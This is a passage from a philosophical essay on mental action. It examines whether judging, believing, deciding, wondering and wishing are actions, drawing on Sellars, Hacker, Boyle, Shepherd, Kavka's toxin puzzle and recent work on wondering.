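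The comparison is less close than it looks, because the pianist knows which phrase she is going to play, while someone reasoning about her car doesn't know what she will conclude. If the pianist's finger hits the wrong note, she has failed to do what she intended. The person reasoning about her car intends only to reach an answer, so she would have succeeded equally well if she had concluded that it was worth repairing. In a paper on the beliefs we commit ourselves to through reflection, Ziff describes reasoning more exactly, as a voluntary activity with an involuntary conclusion. On Ziff's account, to reason consciously is to put oneself in a position to become aware of evidence, and a person begins to make up her mind by doing this with one piece of evidence after another.

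Jenkins's view also covers only judgments that people reach by reasoning. Someone who glances out of the window and judges that it is snowing has not reasoned about anything. On his view she has come to believe something, but not as part of an action. That seems right. The case of the woman on the bench depends on how she reached her judgment. If she went through her morning step by step, trying to remember the key turning in the lock, her judgment was the conclusion of something she did. If she wondered about the door and the answer just came to her, it probably wasn't.

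### Sellars on acts that are not actions

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already drawn a similar line. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, argued that mental acts are not actions but "actualities", by which he meant roughly that some capacity of the mind is at work in them. We can decide to look in the next room, but we can't decide to take it that there is a burglar there. Sellars concluded that neither taking something to be so nor inferring is an action. Pondering what to wear is an action, however, and so is deliberating about whether there is a burglar next door, although both consist of thoughts that are not actions.

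This seems to make it hard to explain how judgments can be correct or incorrect, justified or careless. Rules are usually instructions, and there is no point in instructing someone to do what she can't do on purpose. Sellars answered that some rules are not instructions. He distinguished rules about what people ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. For example, people ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved, but they can't feel it on command. Someone who feels none has not disobeyed an instruction, though something is not as it ought to be.

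The two kinds of rule are connected through training. A child who is learning to talk ought to respond to red things with "This is red." She can't follow this rule at first, since she doesn't yet understand it. But because things ought to be this way, her parents ought to do certain things to bring it about, such as correcting her when she calls a green ball red. Later she learns to think about her own words and thoughts, and can then correct and train herself.

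Sellars illustrated the difference with two men, Jones and Smith. Jones thinks that all men are mortal, and so that no non-mortals are men. Smith thinks that if he is entitled to say the first, he is entitled to say the second. He says the first because he is entitled to, then says the second for the same reason. Both men end up with the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones has inferred one from the other. Smith has reasoned practically about what he may say, and acted on it. If every inference were an action that followed a rule about what to do, we would all be in Smith's position.

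Sellars's distinction allows us to blame a juror, rather than the juror's parents, when he judges from a witness's accent that the witness is lying. Adults can train themselves, and they ought to do many things that make good judgments more likely, such as listening to all the evidence and asking themselves whether they are being fair. We can blame the juror for not doing these things, and call his judgment a bad one, without supposing that he could have judged differently just by choosing to.

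### Believing as a disposition

The dispositional account of belief is older than Ryle. Hacker traces it to the Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions. In the 1930s R. B. Braithwaite held that to believe something is to entertain it and be disposed to act as if it were true. Ryle's version was broader. On his account, a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin is ready to say so and to object when others deny it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters.

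In other work, Sellars used a much simpler formula, on which to believe something is to have a settled disposition to think it. Thinking here is the mental act that Sellars distinguished from an action. The formula explains why people have so many beliefs that they have never judged to be true. Someone can be disposed to think that the book cover isn't green when the question comes up without ever having thought so before. The formula also explains why the student who once thought that time is unreal doesn't believe it, since his disposition to think so was not settled.

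Sellars's formula and Ryle's account have different implications for the woman who hires people. Whenever she considers the matter, she judges that foreign degrees are just as good. Sellars's formula implies that she believes it and that Peacocke's description of her is wrong. On Ryle's account, she has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief, so there may be no straightforward answer to whether she believes it. Ryle's account seems better here, because an applicant she has just turned down would have good reason to doubt that she believes it, even if he knew she was sincere.

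Hacker thinks belief is not a disposition. Some of his arguments rely on the ordinary use of "disposition" for traits of character or temperament. A person can believe something for a few seconds, until she realises it can't be true, but she can't have a kindly disposition for so short a time. She can believe that a friend is arriving on the 12.53, but she can't have a disposition to meet him off that particular train, because human dispositions are general. This is a fair description of how we talk about character, but it is less worrying for philosophers who use "disposition" more broadly, for any readiness, however brief or specific.

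Hacker also has stronger arguments against the broader use. What someone is ready to do depends on what she wants as well as what she believes. A woman who believes that it will rain may take an umbrella, go out without one because she likes getting wet, or lie about the forecast to annoy her brother. Hacker says that her believing does not consist in any of these. A defender can reply that the disposition is conditional on her wishes, so that she will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. But then a definition of belief has to mention wishes, and a definition of wishes would presumably have to mention beliefs.

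Acting "as if it were true" is also hard to explain. Rabbits eat greens as if it were true that vitamins are good for them, but they have no beliefs about vitamins. Many people in Stalin's Russia carefully acted as if Stalin were a benevolent leader because they knew he wasn't. Hacker thinks the phrase makes sense only as "acting as if one believed it", which is no use for explaining belief.

Sellars's formula avoids these difficulties, since it mentions only thinking. It also isn't obviously circular, if Geach is right that we understand judging by analogy with saying and not by way of believing. But another of Hacker's arguments applies to it. "It is Tuesday, but I don't believe it is" and "I believe it is Tuesday, but it isn't" are both absurd, but "I keep thinking it's Tuesday, but it isn't" is sensible after a bank holiday. Someone who says this has a persistent tendency to think that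 it is Tuesday, and corrects herself each time. To avoid counting her as believing that it is Tuesday, a follower of Sellars has to say that a disposition is settled only if the person doesn't reject the thoughts it produces. This is plausible, but it makes belief depend partly on the person's own position on the question, and not just on a tendency for certain thoughts to come to mind.

L. J. Cohen proposed in 1992 that to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act or speak accordingly. Hacker replies that feeling that something is true is usually having a hunch, and a hunch is an inclination to believe. Cohen would then be explaining belief as a disposition to feel inclined to believe. Besides, people believe that two and two make four without having a hunch that it is so. These objections seem decisive if "feel" has its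 everyday meaning, but Cohen might have meant something closer to judging, in which case his view is close to Sellars's.

### Is believing a state?

Most philosophers call belief a mental state, whether or not they also think it is a disposition. Timothy Williamson has described believing as the paradigmatic mental state. Hacker thinks this is a mistake as well. For him, typical mental states are moods and emotional conditions, such as being cheerful, anxious or deep in concentration. They are states of consciousness, so they stop when the person falls asleep, and a phone call can interrupt them. Nobody stops believing that Paris is in France because of either of these. People also get tired of being depressed and worn out by concentrating, but nobody is worn out by believing something. And if someone asks what state of mind Anna is in today, it would be bizarre to answer that she is in a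 state of believing something.

These observations show that believing is very unlike being cheerful. But Hacker allows that other kinds of state, such as good health, continue while people sleep, and he mentions philosophers who call belief a "dispositional state" for this reason. If "state" has this wider sense, nearly everything Hacker says about Paris and sleep is evidence that belief is a state. He has shown that "mental state" is a misleading label, but he hasn't shown that believing belongs in a different category from knowing the way up a hill.

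Hacker's argument about uncertainty is more interesting. If a man is unsure whether he is depressed or just tired, he thinks about himself, for example about how he has been behaving lately. If he is unsure whether he believes that it will rain, he looks at the sky and makes up his mind, rather than discovering a belief he already had. Hacker also points out that if the man believes that it will rain, he must be either right or wrong about the weather, whereas nothing of the kind follows from his being cheerful.

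Hacker concludes that belief may not belong to any illuminating category, and that we should look instead at what people use the word for. Someone who says "I believe you have a beautiful garden" lets the owner know that she has heard about it from others. Someone who says "I believe he is innocent" may be announcing that she is taking a stand. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, is similarly suspicious of the standard picture, on which beliefs are things in the mind that represent the world and interact with desires to cause actions. Both may be right that philosophers are too quick to treat beliefs as objects. But we can say that someone has believed something for twenty years without thinking there is an object inside her, just as we can say that she has been healthy for twenty years.

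### Boyle on believing as an act

Boyle agrees with Hacker that the usual picture makes belief too much like a mood, but he goes further and thinks that believing is itself something we do. In *Active Belief*, Boyle (2011) argues that people control their beliefs mainly by holding them, not by doing things that change them. In his other paper, he criticises what he calls the Process Theory, on which people control their beliefs only on the occasions when they deliberate and then make a judgment.

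The objection is clearest some time after the judgment. Suppose a woman concluded last year that her brother had cheated her, and still believes it. On the Process Theory, her exercise of control ended last year, and the belief is something it left behind. But if someone asks her today why she thinks so, she gives reasons for thinking now that he cheated her, not just an explanation of how she came to believe it. If she finds she no longer has any such reasons, she should give up the belief. Boyle says that when a person believes something, their power to be persuaded by reasons is at work in "a present and persisting act".

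Koziolek (2018), in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, gives the most careful published reply. He explains that Boyle relies on Aristotle's distinction between processes, such as walking to a shop, and activities, such as strolling, and counts believing as an activity. But although people can say "I saw a bird while I was strolling", nobody says "I fried an egg while I was believing that it was Friday". Boyle answers that believing is an "activity in stasis", which involves no commotion.

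For Koziolek, a clear example of such an activity is standing still with a glass of whisky in one's hand. Nothing need change, but the person is intentionally doing something. He then argues that believing isn't like this. We can say "while I was holding the glass", and an activity is made up of smaller happenings, such as the drags and exhalations in smoking a cigarette. Believing doesn't seem to be made up of anything. In this respect it is like being red, which can also last for years without anything going on.

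The comparison with the glass is even worse for Boyle than Koziolek says. If the drinker falls asleep, the glass falls, because holding it takes continuous muscular effort, even if nobody notices it. The woman's belief about her brother lasts through a dreamless night without any such effort. Boyle could say that her power to respond to reasons is still at work while she sleeps, but it is hard to see how this would differ from her simply having the power.

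Koziolek thinks that Boyle has run together two ideas, that belief belongs to reason and that it is an activity, and that only the first is right. Someone who has learnt French has developed her inborn capacity to learn a language. Her knowledge of French is itself a further capacity, which she exercises when she speaks, and it is a state she is in even when she is silent. Koziolek suggests that a belief similarly realises a person's capacity to reason and is also a readiness to do further things for reasons, such as crossing the road because she believes that the shop is on the other side.

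Boyle's supporters are likely to find this disappointing, because they want to explain why we are responsible for our beliefs. Campbell and Greenberg (2023) say in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* that many philosophers who think of the mind as active expect this idea to explain a lot. Koziolek sets out the problem as a clash between four claims: belief is a state; we are directly responsible for our beliefs; we can be directly responsible for them only if they are exercises of our agency; and no state is an exercise of agency. Boyle gives up the first claim. Koziolek is inclined to give up the second and say that we are responsible for our beliefs only indirectly, for instance by being responsible for how we looked into the matter.

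The third claim is at least as doubtful. People are answerable for forgetting a friend's birthday or not noticing that a guest is upset, though neither is an exercise of agency. Sellars's rules about how things ought to be let us criticise such failures without inventing an action behind each one. The woman who believes that her brother cheated her owes him a reason for thinking so, even if she has merely gone on believing it since last year.

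## Deciding and intending

Suppose the woman who believes that her brother cheated her wonders whether to confront him, and on Tuesday decides to do it on Sunday. Deciding to confront him looks more like something she does than concluding that he cheated her. The evidence may have left her no choice about what to believe, but she could have decided to let the matter rest.

Deciding is an event, while intending is a state. A woman who decides to confront a man may then intend to do so for the rest of the week, including while she is asleep. An intention differs from a desire because it settles what a person is going to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone wants clean teeth and believes she needs to see a dentist to get them, but she won't set off until she intends to go.

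Many intentions don't begin with a decision. A man who comes home after dark and reaches for the light switch intends to turn on the light, but he didn't decide to, because it never occurred to him to do anything else. According to *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014), people typically acquire intentions this way when they are not uncertain about what to do. Even someone who has deliberated need not decide. Once she sees which option is best, her uncertainty may end and the intention may follow by itself.

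A person can also decide to do something and never do it. The woman on the bench decided to go home, but her intention lasted only a few seconds, because her friend phoned and she no longer had any reason to go. She still made the decision, just as someone who buys a train ticket and then tears it up has still bought one.

### Settling what to do

Many philosophers think that deciding is an action. On Mele's account, which Shepherd quotes, to decide to do something is to actively form an intention to do it, in a single moment. The deliberation beforehand is not part of the deciding, but the intention begins in the deciding itself.

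We treat decisions like other actions in several ways. An employer can tell an applicant to decide by Friday, and the applicant can put off deciding until Thursday night in case a better offer arrives. If she decides early, she may have a reason for that too, such as wanting a good night's sleep. We also hold people responsible for what they decide. Shepherd's examples are President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan instead of invading, and the basketball player Magic Johnson's decision not to take an open shot with six seconds left in a game.

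None of this is conclusive. People can put something off, or do it when told to, without doing it at will, as with going to sleep. Reasons don't settle the matter either. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher John Gibbons pointed out that a reason can also cause someone to come to want something, and coming to want something is clearly not an action.

A better argument is that deciding settles a question that was open. R. Jay Wallace contrasts finding that one very much wants chocolate cake with resolving to eat a piece. However strong the craving, the question of whether to eat the cake stays open until the person settles it.

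Judging settles questions too, but evenly balanced evidence can leave a person unable to judge. A traveller who sees no reason to prefer either of two trains can still decide to take the earlier one. He can also stop deliberating because the doors are about to close, without learning anything new about either train. Shepherd thinks that people can end their deliberation at will in this way, and that this ability is useful because they often don't know how much time they have. This seems the best reason to think that deciding is something we do even if judging is not.

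### Intending to decide

If deciding is an intentional action, it seems to require an earlier intention to decide. When Johnson took his shot, he already intended to shoot and had a definite idea of how the shot should go. By the same reasoning, a woman who intentionally decides to leave her job must already have intended to decide to leave it. But someone who intends to decide to leave has practically made up her mind. And if she formed that intention by deciding, she must have intended to make that earlier decision too, and so on without end.

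Mele replies that the woman only needs to have intended to decide what to do. That intention can leave the answer open, just as the dog owner's intention to think of a name left the name open. She also doesn't need to have decided to decide. She may simply have formed the intention to settle the matter when she was uncertain, just as the man formed the intention to turn on the light when it was dark.

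This stops the regress but leaves what Shepherd calls a control problem. The woman's intention to settle the matter fits staying as well as it fits leaving, so it can't guide her towards either. Jenann Ismael compares deciding to following a path made of one's own footprints in the sand, which one can't stray from but which offers no guidance.

Hugh McCann avoids the regress differently. He holds that a decision needs no earlier intention, because when people decide, they thereby intend to decide exactly as they do. Shepherd objects that this makes it mysterious how anyone could control which decision they make. The objection seems fair, since an archer who intended only to hit whatever her arrow hit would always succeed, even if she had no control over where it landed.

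Some philosophers conclude that deciding isn't an action. Strawson thought this about most decisions, and Wu describes judging and deciding as "just the automatic culmination of an extended action". On this view, people control their deliberation but not the moment when it ends in an intention.

Shepherd answers by comparing deliberation to skilled movement. In an example he borrows from Randolph Clarke, Sue is dancing to the Grateful Dead. She has not planned to swivel her hips at any particular moment, but she swivels them intentionally. Her intention to dance guides her movements as she listens to the music and notices the other dancers. A person who deliberates has similar skills, such as comparing options and imagining how they would turn out, and forming an intention is another. When the person deliberating notices that an option is good enough, her intention to decide leads her to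 adopt it. The decision gets its content from the option she is attending to, so she does not need to have it in mind beforehand.

Another of Shepherd's examples is Dave, who stands in front of the milk in a supermarket. He likes whole milk on his cereal but wants to lose weight, and he has promised his wife to stop buying it. Suppose he remembers the promise and decides on skimmed milk. He did not choose to remember the promise or to find it important. He also can't adjust his decision while he is making it, whereas Sue can adjust a swivel of her hips as she performs it. But he could have gone on deliberating or bought whole milk anyway, so he has a good deal of control, though of a different kind from Sue's.

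### A threshold in the brain

Carruthers (2025) argues that decisions are not mental actions, although he counts even creative ideas that seem to come out of the blue as actions. His argument relies on a simple laboratory task in which a person presses one key if a cloud of dots is moving mostly to the right and another if it is moving mostly to the left. On his account, neural activity builds up separately for the two options, and the decision is the moment when the activity for one of them reaches a threshold. Unlike a physical action, this event has no significant duration and is not under anyone's control. He concludes that deciding is passive, although it results from competition between processes that represent the person's reasons.

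Carruthers cites an experiment by van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), reported in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, in which participants responded by moving a handle instead of pressing keys. They watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together to the left or right while the others jumped about at random. The proportion moving together varied from none to about half. When they were ready, participants moved the handle to one of four targets. They chose the left or right side to give the dots' direction, and the top or bottom target on that side to show how confident they were. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. The researchers excluded two of the six participants for poor performance and analysed thousands of trials from each of the others.

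When more of the dots moved together, people were faster, more accurate and generally more confident. The researchers explained this with a model in which evidence for "right" and evidence for "left" accumulate in a race, and whichever reaches a fixed level first determines the response. In between 2.0 and 8.8 per cent of trials, depending on the person, the participant set off towards one target and then swerved to another. The participants had seen no new dots, but the brain takes time to process what the eyes see, and roughly the last 400 milliseconds of evidence had arrived too late to affect their first choice. The model could explain the swerves if evidence went on accumulating after the hand had started to move.

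The experiment supports Carruthers less directly than he suggests. Van den Berg and colleagues inferred the race from people's behaviour and did not record their brain activity, although they cite recordings from monkeys and rats that support models of this kind. They also concluded that reaching the threshold ends deliberation only for the purpose of starting to move. A participant who swerved may have made two decisions, or may not have made up her mind until her hand was halfway there. *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025) goes further and disputes the assumption that the brain works in separate stages. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* explains that the brain has mechanisms for perceiving and acting, but does not appear to have one for a separate decision stage between them. If so, there may be no single neural event for Carruthers to identify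 with a decision.

Even if every decision is a momentary threshold crossing, it could still be an action. A pianist finishes a sonata at a particular instant, but finishing it is something she does, because she has been guiding her playing towards the end. Shepherd similarly regards deciding as the part of deliberation that concludes it. A decision happens too quickly for anyone to correct it midway, but a person can guide the deliberation that it completes.

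Control therefore matters more than duration, and the participants had some control. The researchers had trained them to be fast but accurate, and Carruthers accepts that the threshold depends on how people balance speed against accuracy. Someone who knows that a mistake would be serious can wait for more evidence. She can influence how much evidence is enough, even though she doesn't choose the moment when she has enough.

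The task may also be a poor guide to other decisions. The participants answered a factual question about some dots, so what the researchers call a decision is closer to a judgment. They had already decided what to do with the handle when they agreed to follow the instructions. One reader of Carruthers's post asked whether a conditional decision like this, to press one key if the dots go right and another if they go left, might itself be an action. The reader also doubted that one mechanism explains everything we call deciding.

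Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, mentions detecting a faint sound and choosing a new job as decisions that people make with some degree of confidence. They may share that, but they have little else in common. Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that in other kinds of decision the evidence comes from memory and people's own evaluations, which scientists understand less well. Someone choosing between law and nursing has to look for reasons herself, perhaps by talking to nurses or imagining a day in court. No screen supplies her with evidence at a steady rate, and there may be no correct answer. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have pointed out that deliberation can also change what a person prefers. Activity somewhere in her brain may cross a threshold when she decides, but that wouldn't show that she lacks control over her decision, just as the activity of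 her motor neurons doesn't show that she lacks control over her arm.

### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, tells a story that casts doubt on whether people can intend whatever they like. We might expect that they can if deciding is an action that produces intentions. In the story, an eccentric billionaire offers someone one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, she will have the money by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind.

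She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, so she would drink the toxin if the money depended on it. But she knows that by the afternoon, drinking it will gain her nothing. If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, she doesn't intend to drink. Kavka imagines her gritting her teeth as midnight approaches and muttering that she will drink it, but this seems unlikely to help. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a killer to shoot her if she doesn't drink.

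Kavka thought that intentions are dispositions to act that depend on reasons for acting, not "inner performances". If they were inner performances, the woman could simply perform one at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Kavka compared intention to belief, and the puzzle resembles the argument that nobody can judge at will that Goethe visited Stoos.

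The resemblance is only partial. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) discusses cases in which people form an intention because of the benefits of having it. Suppose a man can't choose between two resorts for his holiday, and the question is distracting him from urgent work. He may decide on one now just to get the question off his mind. But if he were wondering which resort was older, he couldn't settle that by choosing an answer, however much it distracted him.

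Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, also objected to Kavka's explanation. He imagined a man called Ted, who is cursed to drink any vial of toxin he comes across and can control only whether he drinks it intentionally. Once Ted has formed an intention, he keeps it and acts on it unless he finds a good enough reason to give it up. If the billionaire makes Ted the same offer, Ted can form the intention and collect the money. He has no good reason to drink the toxin, but he will drink it anyway, so he has no reason to abandon the intention either. Mele concluded that the rest of us can't form the intention because we are certain we won't even try to drink the toxin, not because we lack good reasons to drink it. Rudy-Hiller accepts the example but looks for a deeper explanation. He thinks we can't form the intention because we expect to have no motive that could explain our drinking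 the toxin.

Whichever of them is right about the deeper explanation, Mele's principle limits what people can decide but doesn't imply that deciding is passive. Promising is plainly an action, and it has a similar limit, since nobody can sincerely promise to do something she is certain she won't even try to do.

### Deciding by judging

In some cases there may be no separate act of deciding. Antonia Peacocke, in *How to Think Several Thoughts at Once*, argues that a person can perform one mental action by performing another with a different content. For example, a shopper who means to buy the cheapest laundry detergent compares the prices and judges which one is cheapest. She doesn't have to do anything more to decide which to buy. Although her judgment is about the price and her decision is about what she will do, she makes the decision by making the judgment, much as someone can make her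 brother a present by knitting him a scarf.

Peacocke applies this to judgments about what is best. Allan Gibbard had argued that judging something to be the thing to do just is deciding to do it. Peacocke objects that, through weakness of will, a guest may judge that going home is unquestionably the thing to do and still not decide to go. She therefore proposes that such a judgment is also a decision only when the person has already committed herself to doing whatever is the thing to do, and works out what that is in order to decide. Other standards can work the same way. Someone committed to doing whatever is most fun on Saturdays can decide how to spend the day by judging what would be most fun.

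This explains why we often can't find a moment of deciding that came after we saw what was best. It also affects how much control a person has. The shopper can't judge at will that a more expensive detergent is the cheapest, so as long as she sticks to her policy, she can't decide at will to buy it. Her control consists mainly in having adopted the policy and being able to abandon it. Shepherd might say that she passively acquires an intention once she knows the prices. Peacocke could reply that she compared the prices in order to decide, so she set out to bring about the result.

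The woman on the bench may have decided in this way. If she had already committed to doing whatever was sensible about the door, then when she judged that going back was the sensible thing, she decided to go. If she had made the same judgment but felt torn, because the sun was out and the walk was long, she would still have had to decide.

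## Wondering and wishing

If the woman on the bench had not first wondered about her door, she would have had nothing to judge or decide. Her wish did not lead to a judgement or decision, because she could not go back to that morning and lock it. "Wonder" and "wish" both gave mixed results on the grammatical tests, partly because each verb is used to describe several quite different things.

### Being curious, turning a question over, and having it cross one's mind

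A mathematician has been curious for twenty years whether a certain conjecture about prime numbers is true. This afternoon she spends an hour thinking about it and trying to see what would follow if it were false. In the evening, the question briefly crosses her mind while she is washing the dishes. In each case we could say that she wondered whether the conjecture was true, but only the hour of thinking in the afternoon is plainly an activity. Her curiosity is a state, which she is in even when she is asleep, and the evening thought merely occurs to her, as "goat" occurred to Gail.

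Drucker (2022), in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, distinguishes curiosity from the activity of wondering with the case of a teacher who has to submit grades before the system shuts down and notices a gash on a friend's hand. She can truly think that she is curious how he got it but has no time to wonder about it now. It would make no sense for her to say that she had no time to be curious.

Drucker thinks that someone who says he has wondered since childhood whether there is a God is wrong unless he has thought about the question fairly often. By this standard, the mathematician has wondered about the conjecture for twenty years only if it has come to mind many times. By contrast, she could have been curious about it all along even if she had been too busy to think about it.

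### Friedman on questions

Jane Friedman (2014) explains what these uses have in common by arguing, in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, that wondering, curiosity, inquiry, investigation and suspended judgment have questions as their contents, whereas beliefs have propositions. We can wonder whether the bus is on time but not wonder that it is on time, except in the old-fashioned sense of "be amazed". Propositions are true or false, but a question such as who ate the last slice of pizza is neither, though its answers are. So the woman's wondering, unlike her false judgment about her door, could not be true or false.

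Grammar can mislead here, so Friedman doesn't rely on it alone. We can say that Alice has beliefs about who robbed the bank, but these are ordinary beliefs in propositions that bear on that question. Friedman has a better argument, which appeals to ignorance and which Teague (2024) discusses at length in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*. Someone may wonder about a question without having the concepts needed to think of its possible answers. For example, a small child can wonder why magnets stick to the fridge although she has never heard of anything that could explain it. Her wondering can't consist of attitudes to answers she can't think of.

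None of this settles whether wondering is an act or a state, since Friedman uses "attitude" for states and processes alike. Her later paper, *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), describes an inquiring state of mind. A person is in this state when a question is on her "research agenda". She aims to answer the question and is at least slightly alert to information that bears on it. A detective and a refuse collector may pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into the crime, because only she wants to find out who committed it.

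A person can be in this state without actively pursuing an answer. That fits the mathematician's twenty years of curiosity, since she has presumably listened closely whenever a colleague mentioned prime numbers, but "inquiring" seems a less apt word for it. Pautz (*Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, 2015) pointed out that on Friedman's account someone can inquire into a question for a time without doing anything, bodily or mental, beyond acquiring the attitude. It would be odd to say that the mathematician inquires into the conjecture while she sleeps. Friedman can reply that the sleeper is only in an inquiring state of mind, but then we need something else to explain what was different about the afternoon.

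Ryle's example of the detective suggests that wondering can give a search a direction. Once the detective asks himself whether the gamekeeper did it, he knows to ask where the gamekeeper was that night. The mathematician was active because she was searching, and she knew from her question what to search for.

### Is wondering more like considering or craving?

In Drucker's detailed account of this kind of search, to wonder about a question is to consider enough of its possible answers, as answers to that question, and to stop if one becomes certain of one of them. For example, a woman who sees a dog and wonders what breed it is might first consider whether it is a husky. She compares it with what she knows about huskies, finds that the ears are wrong, and moves on to another breed. She uses only what she already knows. If she looked the breed up, she would be inquiring, which often begins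 with wondering but goes further.

She doesn't choose which breeds come to mind, or exactly how long to spend on each. Drucker thinks mental mechanisms determine this, and that their function is to improve her beliefs about the answer. He compares them to whatever gives a runner an efficient stride. The runner decides to run, and perhaps where and how fast, but she need not care about saving energy or even think about it. Guidance by these mechanisms also distinguishes wondering from mind-wandering.

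On this account people can wonder about something without wanting to know the answer. Drucker imagines a man who has mislaid his phone and passes the time by wondering whether the word "power" is Germanic or Romance in origin. The ending "-er" looks Germanic, but he remembers the French "pouvoir". He doesn't care about the answer and wouldn't be frustrated if someone interrupted him. Similarly, a person with five minutes to spare may start a game of chess she knows she can't finish. She makes moves aimed at winning, though she plays only to pass the time.

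Drucker's account excludes the child with the magnet, because she can't consider possible answers if she can't think of any. It also excludes the mathematician's thought at the sink, because she had no time to consider anything. Drucker could say that he is describing only the activity of wondering, but people also use "wonder" for momentary thoughts, as in "I wondered for a second whether I'd left the oven on."

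Deigan raises a more fundamental objection in *Wondering as Appetitive Desire*. Drucker notes that "wondering whether bats evolved from mice" can answer the question of what someone was doing, and takes this as evidence that wondering is an activity. But "I'm craving chocolate" is also good English, even though craving is something that happens to a person. Deigan finds that "wonder" consistently behaves like "crave" and "yearn". Nobody carefully craves chocolate or craves it to please her boss, and nobody wonders where her keys are in those ways either, though she can carefully consider where they might be, and her boss can tell her to. If wondering were just considering possible answers, it would be hard to see why "wonder" and "consider" differ so much.

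Deigan concludes that to wonder is to have an *appetitive desire* to know or find out, one that assails a person as a craving does. This explains why a reviewer may wonder who wrote an anonymous manuscript even though, out of fairness, she would rather not know. It also explains why money can't make people wonder. In another of Deigan's examples, a billionaire will give Ann a million dollars if she comes to know who won a race that doesn't interest her, and a friend is going to tell her at noon tomorrow. Ann wants to know who won, but she isn't wondering. In a similar case from Teague, a student rushes through the easy exam questions to leave time for the hardest one. She is hurrying because she wants to know the answer to that question, but she is deliberately not thinking about it yet.

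Teague replies that the man who doesn't care where the word "power" comes from must at least want to understand the question better, because he compares word endings and recalls relevant evidence. But Drucker's runner shows that people can do something efficiently without wanting to be efficient, so the man may improve his understanding without wanting to. Deigan argues more convincingly that the man has given himself a brief appetite for the answer, just as people who play a game for exercise find that they want to win once they start. This doesn't always work, since someone can ask herself whether she has eaten an odd or an even number of grapes in her life and find that she doesn't wonder about it.

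Deigan and Drucker seem to be describing different things that often go together. "I couldn't help wondering" reports the pull of a question, while "I spent the whole journey wondering whether to take the job" reports what someone did in response. Deigan's evidence suggests that "wonder" emphasises the pull, so we switch to "consider" or "think about" when we want to say that someone thought about a question carefully or on request. Whichever verb we use, the mathematician's hour of work was active. She didn't choose to feel drawn to the conjecture, but she could try another approach when the first one failed, or put the problem aside to cook dinner.

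Sellars mentioned another kind of case, in which a person sets out to wonder aloud about the weather. She clearly performs an action, but the action is talking. She might say "I wonder if it'll rain" just to fill a silence, without being curious about the answer.

### Wishing, making a wish, and wishing someone luck

A girl makes a wish as she blows out the candles on her birthday cake. She makes it when her family tells her to, and she may choose it carefully or hurry because the wax is dripping. Making the wish is a mental action by Peacocke's standard, since she intends to make a wish and knows when she has made it. But she doesn't have to want what she wishes for. She may want a bicycle but wish for world peace because she thinks she should.

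Wishing someone luck is also an action, but normally a public one. A tennis player wishes her opponent luck by saying "Good luck" or writing it on a card. J. L. Austin grouped this use of "wish" with "bless" and "toast", verbs for things people do in saying something. Even if the player hopes her opponent loses, she has still wished him luck, though insincerely. Perhaps she could also wish him luck silently as he walks onto the court, though this seems closer to what the girl does with her candles.

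Wishing that something were so is different. A man stuck in a meeting wishes it were Friday without being asked to or setting out to. He also can't wish for just anything at will. If someone offered him a thousand pounds to wish that he had been born in a different month, he could say the words, or make that wish over a cake, but neither would make him mind which month he was born in. As with the millionaire who pays for a belief, the money gives him only a reason to want to have the wish.

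The man can dwell on his wish, however. He can imagine Friday evening in detail, or stop himself and listen to the speaker. Dwelling on the wish is something he does, and it may strengthen the wish, but a person can wish for something without dwelling on it. A woman may also keep wishing that she had stayed at university even though she would rather stop thinking about it.

### Wishing, wanting, hoping and intending

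The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* groups wishing with desiring and hoping, as attitudes that the world is supposed to fit. Wishing is the odd one out because of what the verb usually requires the person to believe. "I wish I had a sister" is a sensible thing to say only if the speaker thinks she has no sister. "I wish it would rain" requires a little less, since she may not be sure that it won't, but she doesn't expect it to. The past-tense form of the verb after "wish" marks this, as it does in "if I had a sister". (Other constructions work differently. "I wish to see the manager" is just a formal way of saying "I want to".)

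People can want what they already have, but to wish for something, they must believe they lack it. Deigan quotes an example from the linguist Sabine Iatridou, "I live in Bolivia because I want to live in Bolivia," which makes sense. "I live in Bolivia, and I wish I lived in Bolivia" does not. The belief may be false, so the woman on the bench could wish that she had locked her door even though she had locked it. Once she learned this from her friend, she could be glad that she had locked it but could no longer wish that she had.

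Kyle Blumberg has argued that the content of a wish is also closely tied to the person's beliefs. Suppose a man hears a noise downstairs, wrongly thinks there is a burglar, and wishes the burglar would leave. There is no burglar for his wish to be about, so it is hard to say what he wishes without mentioning what he believes.

Hoping requires the matter to be open. While the woman was still wondering about her door, she could hope that she had locked it. After she judged that she had not, she could only wish that she had. Intending is narrower than hoping, because people can intend only what they think they can at least try to do, and nobody can try to have done something this morning. But people often wish that the past had been different. In *Lecture 8* of his Gifford Lectures, Henry Price gives the example of someone who wishes that yesterday had been a happy day instead of a wretched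 one.

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out. If a man says he wants to learn Italian but has owned a textbook for ten years without opening it, we may doubt that he wants to. Anscombe distinguished this kind of wanting from wishing, which she thought we typically express with "if only". The mark of an idle wish is that the person does nothing to fulfil it, whether or not they could.

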